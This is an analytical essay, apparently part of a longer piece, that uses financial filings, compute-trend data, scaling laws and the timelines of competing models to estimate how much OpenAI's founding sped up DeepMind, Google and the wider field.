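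Everyone on Brockman's list already had a job in AI or an offer of one, so hiring them only moved researchers within the field. Goodfellow is the clearest example, since he joined OpenAI in 2016 and was back at Google by January 2018. On launch day, Musk advised the team to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees. That might have brought new researchers into the field, but he wanted OpenAI to get them "before they achieve a breakthrough", which suggests he expected other laboratories to want them soon afterwards.

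OpenAI also lost some of these contests. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that it was losing people, but "pretty much only on comp" (pay). Recruits who accepted less than the market rate were in effect donating the difference. Brockman thought Sutskever, for example, had contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google.

### Whether DeepMind's spending changed pace

As a British company, DeepMind has to file accounts, which allow a rough test of whether it spent more once it had a rival. The totals below come from these filings, starting with the accounts for 2014 and 2015. The staff costs come from press reports on the same filings: Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*, Lanxon's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses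 $572 Million* (2019), and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*.

| Year | Total costs (£ million) | Change | Staff and related costs (£ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 38 | | | |
| 2015 | 54 | +42% | 44 | |
| 2016 | 164 | +203% | 105 | +137% |
| 2017 | 334 | +104% | 200 | +91% |
| 2018 | 568 | +70% | 398 | +99% |
| 2019 | 717 | +26% | 468 | +18% |

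DeepMind's total costs grew by 42% in the year before OpenAI's launch and tripled in the year after it. Part of that increase is bookkeeping. Quartz reported that the 2016 accounts include a £41.1 million "management service fee", which covers property and the running of computer systems. All non-staff costs in 2015 came to only about £10 million, so a charge of that size must have been new. Without it, total costs still rose by 127%. In DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2017), the directors attributed the increase to employment and payroll costs.

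The timing fits the idea that OpenAI made DeepMind spend more, but it also fits other explanations. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which gave Google a strong reason to expand the laboratory. Google had bought DeepMind only two years earlier and was probably going to enlarge it anyway. DeepMind also began health research in 2015, and Business Insider mentions doctors among its expensive recruits. According to The Standard, its competitors for researchers included Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, all far richer than OpenAI. The exchange rate may also have raised DeepMind's costs in pounds, because the pound fell in 2016 and any Alphabet shares it gave its staff were priced in dollars.

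Altman's figures allow a generous guess at OpenAI's share of the rise in DeepMind's staff costs. If DeepMind raised the pay of 100 researchers by $150,000 each purely because of OpenAI, that would cost about £11 million a year, less than a fifth of the £60 million by which its staff costs rose in 2016. OpenAI had only about 40 staff at the beginning of 2017, so DeepMind probably risked losing fewer than 100 researchers to it.

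DeepMind's growth slowed sharply in 2019, the year Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI. If OpenAI had been the main reason for DeepMind's growth, that growth should have continued as OpenAI became a stronger rival. DeepMind may have reached a size that Google was happy with, but the slowdown still weakens the case for OpenAI as the main cause.

Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more research, either. Hassabis said in 2017 that DeepMind had around 700 employees, so its staff costs that year were about £286,000 per person. Using its 2020 headcount of around 1,000, the 2019 figure was about £468,000. These are crude averages, since staff costs include travel and software as well as pay, but they suggest that more than half the increase between 2017 and 2019 came from a higher cost per person. Paying the same researcher more brings AGI closer only if it attracts people from outside the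 field or persuades researchers to stay in it. DeepMind also spent a small amount on enlarging the field, giving £8.1 million to universities in 2017.

### How large OpenAI was

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an inventory of OpenAI's and other laboratories' resources, which OpenAI later published. OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the graphics chips on which laboratories train neural networks, or about 11 GPUs per person. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind, he wrote, allowed each researcher 50 and had rented another 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo.

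By Sutskever's estimate, OpenAI's 600 GPUs amounted to 0.6% of Brain's total. He was guessing at his competitors' secrets in a letter that asked for more money, so he may have guessed high. But even if Brain had only a tenth of the GPUs he thought it had, OpenAI's 600 would amount to 6% of Brain's total. Anyone who left Google for OpenAI in 2016 or 2017 probably had fewer chips to work with afterwards, which may have slowed them down. Sutskever had also heard that Brain's neural network runs used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. If so, Google's two laboratories were already competing with each other for chips.

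He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. DeepMind's costs in 2017 were about $433 million. In January 2018 Karpathy made a similar comparison to persuade Musk that OpenAI could not keep up. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, not counting compute, and guessed that they had since reached about half a billion a year. The first figure was somewhat high, since the filed total for 2016 was $213 million, including at least part of the cost of computers. The second was about right. Both sums were small for Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose 2016 profit Karpathy put at about $20 billion. Lanxon reported that by the end of 2018 DeepMind owed its owner £883 million and had a written assurance of support for at least another year.

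OpenAI's announced $1 billion makes it look much richer than it was. Musk chose the figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", though he also said the commitment was real and he would cover whatever other donors didn't. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions in donations and was unsure about more. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions. A rival that took the billion at face value would have overestimated OpenAI and, by the logic of Musk's advice to overestimate competitors, might have hurried for no good reason. The letters contain no evidence that DeepMind made this mistake.

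### Microsoft's computers

Microsoft first offered OpenAI cheap computing in September 2016. It would supply GPU time with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. In return OpenAI would try out Microsoft's AI software and promote its Azure cloud service to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion. Four days later Microsoft was willing to give "a full $50m", apparently the value of the discount, with no duty to promote anything and either side free to end the deal at any time. Musk accepted, as long as Microsoft didn't use the deal in its marketing.

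The Microsoft deal was worth about $20 million of computing a year at list prices, roughly a tenth of what DeepMind spent in 2016. Some of that capacity would probably have stood idle otherwise, because Altman had at first asked only for spare machine time. OpenAI's staff then wanted more certainty, and the draft terms promised them access to new GPU clusters that Microsoft planned to open at the end of 2016. Microsoft was building those clusters anyway, so the deal mostly moved computing power from other customers to OpenAI.

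The deal may have had more effect on Microsoft than on the amount of computing in the field. The stated aims included speeding up deep learning on Azure and attracting a new generation of developers. OpenAI gave Microsoft a well-known customer three years before the much larger investment of 2019. Google could have had the same benefit. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft", so until then some of the money donors gave for a counterweight to Google was being spent on Google's computers.

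### What Google got "for free"

A small laboratory can speed up a large one by giving it ideas. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind's papers credited OpenAI's algorithm for their results with simulated bodies. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, a way of training AI by trial and error that keeps each change to the system's behaviour small, and DeepMind had used an older version. OpenAI's research did reach DeepMind, but DeepMind might have had the algorithm without OpenAI. Its main inventor was Schulman, whom DeepMind had tried to hire, and he might have developed it there or stayed in academia and published it.

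Such transfers might still matter more than OpenAI's size suggests. On 31 January 2018 Karpathy warned Musk that open research by a weak laboratory would help Google "for free". He based this on his view that AI's core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that a new idea did little without computing power, data and infrastructure.

If OpenAI had published a technique that cut the computing needed for a given result by 10%, then on Sutskever's estimates OpenAI would have saved the equivalent of 60 GPUs and Google Brain the equivalent of 10,000, about 17 times as many as OpenAI owned. Donors who had funded the research to restrain Google would have strengthened it instead.

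How much this mattered depends on the number of such tricks, and OpenAI had produced few by then. In the same exchange, Brockman listed ten leading results from the previous five years to show how well OpenAI compared. One of them, a bot that played one-against-one Dota 2, came from OpenAI. Three more were earlier work by researchers then at OpenAI, a fourth was work Goodfellow had done as a student, and the rest came from DeepMind, Facebook and Nvidia. Brockman also said that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. Karpathy credited Google with about a third of all research in the field, so OpenAI was probably learning more from Google than Google was from OpenAI.

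Musk called Karpathy's analysis "exactly right". By 26 December 2018 he was more pessimistic, telling the others that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Musk was not neutral, since he had left the board by then and had told Newell a month earlier that he would attempt a counterweight through Tesla. But if he was roughly right, OpenAI gave Google little reason to hurry before 2019 and affected it mainly through its free research. His 0% estimate applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change dramatically, and they did when it took Microsoft's money. The estimate is sometimes cited as a famously bad forecast, but it is better evidence that the laboratory of 2015,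 with the funding its founders had arranged, was not going to be a serious competitor.

### Looking for a break in the long series

If OpenAI sped up the whole field, the trend in some long-run measure of AI might have changed after the company's founding in December 2015, the release of GPT-3 in 2020 or the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The measure with the longest history is the amount of computation used to train the largest models.

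OpenAI published the first well-known estimate of growth in AI training computation. In *AI and Compute*, a May 2018 post, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. The largest run in their data was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, so OpenAI did not lead in computation in its first two years. The post may also have had some influence, because investors and competitors could see from it how quickly their spending would have to grow to keep up.

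Later estimates are lower. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the computation used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It repeated the analysis in 2024 with many more models, found four- to fivefold growth and concluded that the trend had held. Its current estimate is 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and about fivefold for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The November 2026 edition of its *Trends in AI* still puts the rate at fivefold, a doubling every 5.2 months.

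None of the three dates stands out. The fivefold rate since 2020 is slightly higher than the 4.4-fold average, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the two figures cover different sets of models. Even if the difference is real, five years at the higher rate would put the largest models only about five months ahead of the old trend. The rate for the largest models has apparently not risen since ChatGPT's release, despite the enormous investment that followed.

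A steady trend doesn't rule out an effect either. Suppose Google had lost interest in ever larger models, and growth would have slowed to 3.5-fold a year if OpenAI hadn't kept it at 4.4-fold. The graph would be a straight line, but after five years the field would be 11 months ahead of where it would have been without OpenAI. A single jump forward by a few months would also be very hard to see. Two of the earliest models in Epoch's table, published by university groups less than five months apart in 2010, differ in computation by a factor of about 150. A change by a factor of two or three is easy to miss in data like that, though the very largest models follow the trend more closely.

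Changes in spending don't line up neatly with OpenAI's releases. DeepMind's total costs rose from £780 million in 2020 to £1,254 million in 2021, the year after GPT-3, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022). They fell to £1,010 million in 2022 and rose to £1,391 million in 2023, the year after ChatGPT. They fell again in 2024, to £1,114 million, because other parts of Google charged DeepMind less for their services. These accounts cover only one British subsidiary, and they became an even poorer guide to Google's AI spending after Google merged Brain into DeepMind in 2023. Spending has clearly grown across the industry, and Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year.

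AI capability has grown faster since 2024, according to Epoch, which combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, so its critics can reasonably argue that it caused the faster growth, although the release came nearly nine years after the company's founding. The index compares recent language models, so it can't show whether anything changed in 2015.

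### Why a break doesn't identify its cause

The one study that found a break at the time of OpenAI's founding is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. It reports that a new group of models appeared in late 2015, needing 10 to 100 times as much computation as others of the time. But the group began with AlphaGo, which DeepMind had built before OpenAI existed, so the timing is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence.

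The computation used in the largest training runs would have risen with or without a new laboratory. By 2017, as Sutskever told Musk, laboratories could combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so any company with a lot of chips could train much larger models. Better hardware also increases the computation in these runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the growth since 2018 mainly to larger numbers of chips, and partly to longer training and better chips. OpenAI could have affected how many chips companies bought and how long they ran them, but it had little to do with the quality of the chips, at least in its early years.

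Researchers can't isolate OpenAI's effect by comparing laboratories that knew about it with similar ones that didn't, because every serious laboratory read its papers and watched what it did. Companies also order chips and build data centres years in advance, so a rise in spending after a release may result from a decision that managers made before it. Internal documents that give the reasons for a decision would be better evidence than any graph.

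### From spending to months

Even if we don't know what caused the growth, we can use its rate to convert extra computing power into time. If the computation in the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches *k* times today's level after ln *k* / ln *g* years. A company that jumps to that level today is therefore that many years ahead of the trend. At fivefold annual growth, doubling the computation puts a company 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead, and a tenfold jump puts it about 17 months ahead. Faster growth would make these leads shorter.

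| Growth per year | Months gained by doubling early | Months gained by a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (AI chips sold, Epoch) | 9 | 30 |
| 4.4-fold (notable models since 2010, Epoch) | 6 | 19 |
| 5-fold (largest language models since 2020, Epoch) | 5 | 17 |
| 11.5-fold (largest runs 2012–2018, Amodei and Hernandez) | 3 | 11 |

These months reflect growth in computing power alone, but capability also depends on better algorithms. If better algorithms were worth another threefold increase a year (an invented figure), effective computing power would grow fifteenfold a year. Doubling the computation would then gain three months instead of five, and increasing it tenfold would gain ten months instead of 17.

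Whether a speed-up of some months lasts until AGI depends on the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold. The largest runs are therefore taking a rising share of the world's chips, or using them for longer, and this can't go on forever. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is still outside the leading laboratories, but expects that the laboratories' growth may slow once they control much more of it.

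Suppose that the largest run uses 1% of the world's AI computing power and can never use more than 20%. If its share doubles every year, it reaches the limit after about 4.3 years. If one laboratory jumps to 2% today, it reaches the limit a year sooner. The field is five months ahead until then, but after 4.3 years the largest run uses 20% of the same chips with or without the jump, so the lead has gone. In this example, OpenAI could bring AGI closer only if AGI arrived before the lead disappeared, or if excitement about its models led manufacturers to make more chips.

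By the same arithmetic, adding OpenAI's 600 GPUs in 2017 to Google Brain's supposed 100,000 raises the total by 0.6%, which is worth about a day and a half of growth at 4.4-fold a year. The 5,000 that Sutskever wanted would have been worth 12 days. These figures understate OpenAI's whole effect, because a laboratory with different ideas can do more with 600 GPUs than a large one would with 600 extra. But they show that OpenAI's own equipment in its early years can't have brought AGI forward noticeably.

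A change of strategy at a company that already had the chips could have had a far larger effect. If Google had put 10% of its GPUs into one training run in 2017 instead of 1%, it would have moved about 19 months ahead of the trend without buying any more. Google was sometimes willing to concentrate its computing power. Earlier that year, according to Sutskever, it had used about a hundred times the usual amount to optimise the design of a single image classifier.

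## Language models: whether they came sooner, and how rivals answered

In 2017 Google had enough chips to train a far larger language model than any it built over the next three years. OpenAI had far fewer chips, but in May 2020 it published GPT-3, which was ten times the size of its nearest competitor. If the founding of OpenAI brought AGI closer, it probably did so through large language models, which companies now hope to develop into AGI.

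### From the Transformer to GPT-3

The basic design came from Google, whose researchers published the Transformer in June 2017. It is a neural network that compares the words in a passage with one another to determine which matter for the task. Most earlier language networks processed words one at a time, so adding chips did little to speed up their training. A Transformer can process a whole passage in parallel, so a company with thousands of chips can use them to train it faster.

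OpenAI took up the design a year later. It trained a Transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapted it to particular tasks with far fewer examples. The result, GPT, had about 100 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. Two Google researchers had tried something similar with an older kind of network in 2015. Four months after GPT, Google published BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Its larger version had 340 million parameters. Google made the smaller version the same size as GPT to compare the two, so OpenAI was already influencing Google's work in 2018. But BERT did better, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) attributes the "gold rush" of ever larger language models to BERT's success.

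*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, traces the growth in model size from GPT-2 onward. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia then built a model with 8 billion, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Three other companies thus held the record for the largest model during the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so language models were growing quickly even when OpenAI was not in the lead.

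GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Its main novelty was that it could do a new task after being shown a few examples in the prompt, without further training. GPT-2 could barely do this, and answered only 4% of the questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge. On a quiz called TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 71% correctly after seeing some examples, beating every other system that had to answer from memory, including those trained for the purpose.

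### What the scaling laws predict

OpenAI had reason to expect a larger model to do better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers of different sizes and measured their loss. A model's loss is low if it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. They found that it falls along a smooth curve as any of three things increases, provided that the other two are not holding the model back:

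- With the number of parameters *N*, the loss is proportional to *N* to the power −0.076. Doubling *N* lowers it by about 5%.
- With the amount of training text *D*, the power is −0.095, and doubling *D* lowers the loss by about 6%.
- With the computation *C*, divided in the best way between a larger model and more text, the power is −0.050. Doubling *C* lowers the loss by about 3%.

These gains look small, but a small drop in loss turned out to bring a large gain in what a model could do. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right next word a probability of about 14%, and ten times the computation would raise this to about 17%. In the same month, *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020) quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht asking whether OpenAI's staff had "never heard of the law of diminishing returns". The scaling laws do describe diminishing returns,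 but they held across several orders of magnitude with no sign of breaking down.

Publishing the scaling laws mattered because they let a company estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. A laboratory can cheaply train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger. Kaplan and colleagues' largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters. By their formula, a model of GPT-3's size would have a loss about 30% lower if trained on enough text. The formula can't be used to predict whether such a model would be useful. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that learning from examples in the prompt would also improve with size, and they trained GPT-3 to test this.

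According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), Hestness and colleagues suggested in 2017, before OpenAI did, that deep learning improves predictably with scale. The idea was public for about three years before anyone spent tens of millions of dollars on it. GPT-3 probably did more than the scaling formulas to persuade other companies to spend.

### How long the others took

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined how GPT-3's methods spread to other developers. It found that DeepMind's Gopher was the first model better than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and that Meta's OPT was the first successful attempt to copy it, after 23 months. The table adds other models of similar size and counts the months from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, to each announcement.

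| Model | Developer | Parameters (billion) | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 18 May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 11 August 2021 | 14 |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 11 October 2021 | 16 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 8 December 2021 | 18 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | 4 April 2022 | 22 |
| OPT | Meta | 175 | 3 May 2022 | 23 |

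Gopher appears at 18 months in the table because DeepMind waited a year to disclose it. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results.

OpenAI also waited before publishing. Rethink Priorities estimates that the GPT-3 paper could have come out four months sooner and the Gopher paper nine months sooner. By those earlier dates, DeepMind was about 13 months behind. OpenAI's lead over its strongest competitor was 7, 13 or 18 months, depending on how it is measured. The 13-month figure seems the fairest because it excludes both laboratories' publication delays.

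Google had the means to go faster. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) lists Meena, a chatbot that Google trained in December 2019, at 1.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, over a third of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. If Google had then increased the computation in its largest language run fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the field, it would have reached GPT-3's level around August 2020. Instead, the next two Google models in the paper took less computation than Meena, because Google was working on designs that run only a small part of the network for each word. This was a reasonable way to save money, but it meant Google didn't test what scale alone could do.

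### From a lag to an acceleration

OpenAI's lead is only a rough guide to how much earlier large language models arrived because of it, since rivals were partly copying and might have taken longer without OpenAI. Rae and colleagues based the design of DeepMind's Gopher on the GPT-2 paper, with two changes, and trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same amount as GPT-3. They also credit GPT-3 with achieving the gains that the scaling laws had predicted. Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but were held back by not knowing how useful such models were and how predictably they improved. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to other developers, ahead of donated computing power and free software.

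There are other reasons why OpenAI's lead overstates how much it sped up language models. Google announced LaMDA in 2021 but didn't open it to the general public, so release dates make rivals look slower than they were. Without OpenAI, the people who built GPT-3 would also have worked somewhere else, and several of them would probably have gone on studying language models.

Rethink Priorities made the only direct counterfactual estimate. It thinks that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as good as GPT-3 about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. The estimate assumes that OpenAI still existed and had already published GPT-2, so it is probably too low for a world without the company.

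The growth in model size gives a second estimate. Excluding OpenAI's models, the record rose from BERT's 340 million parameters in October 2018 to Microsoft's 17 billion in February 2020, a fiftyfold increase in 16 months. At that rate, somebody else would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion in about November 2020, six months after GPT-3. That date may be too early, because some of these companies were trying to beat GPT-2 and each further step cost more. Rethink Priorities puts the computing cost of GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, at around $49 million. Without GPT-2's example, a company might well have questioned whether such a model was worth the money.

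Without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 would therefore probably have come between six months and about two years later, with the longer delay if nobody else had been willing to take the risk. About a year is a reasonable guess. It is hard to be more precise because the answer depends on what a few managers at Google would have approved in 2020 or 2021.

The gain from GPT-3 may not last until AGI. In its scaling laws, OpenAI also mistakenly advised developers to use additional computation mostly for larger models. With ten times the computation, a developer was supposed to use 5.4 times as many parameters but less than twice as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models needed far more text for their size. Rethink Priorities estimates that following DeepMind's advice cuts the computation for a model like GPT-3 by about two thirds, which equals around eight months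 of growth in computation at the fivefold annual rate. DeepMind had made the same mistake with Gopher, apparently by following OpenAI. So DeepMind's correction was worth nearly as much to the field as OpenAI's head start, though some of it only made up for a delay that OpenAI had caused.

### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

DeepMind had greater resources but didn't build GPT-3 first, partly because Hassabis doubted that language was the way to AGI. DeepMind's original business plan called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" a mistaken hypothesis, according to *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis. Hassabis thought that an AI had to act in the world, or in something like a game, to understand what words refer to, and that a system could read all of Wikipedia and still not know that a dropped glass will smash.

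Hassabis told Mallaby that he had misjudged this, because people who have experienced the world pass on some of what they know when they correct a language model's answers. He had also expected human behaviour to be so varied that even the whole internet would capture very little of it. He would have guessed that a system trained on about 14 trillion words would be "pathetic", but he now calls language models "unreasonably effective".

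Even after DeepMind had built its language model Gopher, Oriol Vinyals, who worked on it, told Fortune (2021) that DeepMind didn't consider language or scale "the only way to go" and studied them as part of a broader portfolio.

A former DeepMind researcher gives a different explanation in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written after ChatGPT came out. DeepMind's successes, such as AlphaGo and the protein model AlphaFold, had clear targets, and everyone could tell when the system had reached them. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew how long it would have to train before the results mattered. DeepMind also rewarded papers in the best academic journals and conferences, whose reviewers often reject engineering work as lacking novelty. OpenAI cared more about building systems that impressed users, and relatively few of GPT-3's authors had a conventional academic background in machine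 learning. OpenAI also had something to prove in 2019, because people commonly saw it as lacking a clear focus.

DeepMind was also under little pressure to make products. Google funded it, so its scientists could pursue open-ended research without worrying much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. OpenAI, by contrast, had to impress investors and customers.

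These recollections and explanations all date from after language models were known to work. They are consistent with Kahn's report from January 2020, before GPT-3, that few researchers outside OpenAI believed in its approach. They also suggest that without OpenAI as a rival, DeepMind would have built large language models later than Gopher's date implies. They apply less well to Google Brain, which built BERT and Meena and was already enlarging its language models for Google's own products. Without OpenAI, Brain would probably have been the lab most likely to build something like GPT-3 in 2021.

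### Microsoft's billion

Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in July 2019 paid for much of what followed. Under the terms Kahn describes, Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so part of the money would return to Microsoft. The investment gave Microsoft no ownership of AGI.

An internal email shows why Microsoft's managers wanted the deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates about OpenAI on 12 June 2019. The email came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, though much of the court copy is blacked out (Confino 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*).

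In the legible part of *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admits that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to win games. He took them more seriously once they began using their equipment for language. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, even though Google had published the design, because Microsoft's computing infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google already had BERT at least six months before Microsoft started, which gave it a year's start in putting the model into products. Scott thought Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good", and he concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella replied the same day, copying his finance chief, that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

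In the legible part of Scott's email, all of his concrete examples come from Google, and OpenAI appears only as one of three ambitious laboratories. Microsoft was reacting to Google and would have had the same worry without OpenAI. It would probably have spent the money on its own teams, which Scott considered talented but small and in need of time to learn. They may have needed less time than he feared, since eight months after his email Microsoft announced the 17-billion-parameter model, then the largest of its kind.

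The investment still made a difference because it gave Microsoft's money to people who already wanted to build very large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre on 10,000 GPUs for about 15 days, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. That was about 17 times as many GPUs as the whole company had in July 2017. Altman had been confident of raising only tens of millions of dollars from donors, so OpenAI would have struggled to pay for GPT-3 as a charity. Microsoft was ready to spend because it feared Google, and the money produced GPT-3 within a year because OpenAI had already been founded.

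Kahn also says the corporate race for AGI began before OpenAI, in 2013, when DeepMind showed an algorithm that had taught itself to play Atari games. Google bought DeepMind, and Facebook, which had also wanted it, set up its own laboratory. In Kahn's account, AlphaGo's victory in 2016 strengthened the impression that Google's parent company was ahead, which helped it hire researchers and possibly sell cloud computing. Microsoft already had reasons to want a famous AI project before OpenAI had done anything notable.

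### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was an improved successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so it was a smaller technical step than GPT-3 had been. But anyone could use ChatGPT for free, and Google feared for its search engine, its main source of income. Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*.

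The emergency made Google more willing to release AI. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI. Google announced a chatbot called Bard in February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a model that Google had announced 22 months earlier but held back. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that a competitor shortens the time a developer takes before release. It is much weaker evidence that AI capabilities came earlier, because Google already had the model.

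Without ChatGPT, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to American users in August 2022. In November, two weeks before ChatGPT, it released Galactica, a language model for science, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google after it declined to release the chatbots they had worked on, and their startup, Character.AI, opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. None of these drew as much attention as ChatGPT, but they suggest that ChatGPT brought the public breakthrough forward by a year or so at most, and much of that speedup depended on OpenAI's decisions in 2022.

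In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis, which may have sped up its research more than the code red did. DeepMind had trained Gopher and Google Research had trained PaLM, both very large language models, on Google's chips. A single group could put more of those chips into one model and so get ahead of the trend in computing power.

DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 by the end of 2020, so the *LLM History Series*, a set of slides, is too harsh in describing it as catching up with OpenAI in the early 2020s "from a standing start". DeepMind had the technology but no product for the public. ChatGPT led Google to make one a priority and release it.

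The merger also bound DeepMind more closely to Google. Hassabis and his co-founder Suleyman had earlier secured a $1 billion pledge from Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first donors, to help make DeepMind independent. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, according to Axios, but Google never agreed to it. The plan failed before ChatGPT, so OpenAI did not cause its failure, but the competition that followed ChatGPT gave Google another reason to keep DeepMind close. OpenAI's founders had worried about Google's control of DeepMind, which grew after OpenAI succeeded.

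### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic is the competitor most directly connected to OpenAI's founding. Six people who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper were among Anthropic's founders in 2021, including the paper's first two authors, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann. The six also included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on the scaling laws, and Dario Amodei, who supervised both projects. They brought what they had learned about training large models, and OpenAI could not have prevented this by keeping its models secret.

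Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, wrote in a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers that March, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. This is the company's own account, and a young company may also have had practical reasons to wait. If the account is accurate, Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year because it thought a release would push others to hurry, and released it after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had removed that reason.

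Without OpenAI, most of Anthropic's founders would probably have worked in universities or at Google, where Amodei worked before he joined OpenAI. They might still have left to start a company, as Shazeer and De Freitas did, but they would have been less likely to meet, to learn how to train the largest models so early, and to fall out with their employer over how to do it safely. Critics can attribute Anthropic to OpenAI's founding more fairly than they can any other later entrant.

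xAI owes its existence to Musk's quarrel with OpenAI as well as to OpenAI's success. He founded it in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT, when investors were eager to back AI companies. But his interest in AGI was older than OpenAI. He had invested in DeepMind, and in 2014 he warned publicly that something seriously dangerous might happen within five to ten years. A world without OpenAI would still have contained a rich man who wanted to keep AGI from Google, so the founding probably influenced the date and form of his company more than its existence.

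xAI also drew on Google for its staff. Igor Babuschkin and Toby Pohlen, two members of its founding team, are among Gopher's authors. Another of Gopher's authors, Arthur Mensch, co-founded the French company Mistral in the same year. DeepMind had thus trained founders for two of OpenAI's new competitors. ChatGPT helped them to raise money, but people who could build large language models would have been in demand once any company had a popular one.

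### Google back in front, and behind again

Google's response eventually worked. In late 2025 its Gemini 3 outperformed every rival's model, and its quick growth in users put pressure on ChatGPT. OpenAI declared a code red of its own, according to Nolan. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise had been how effective Google's counterattack was.

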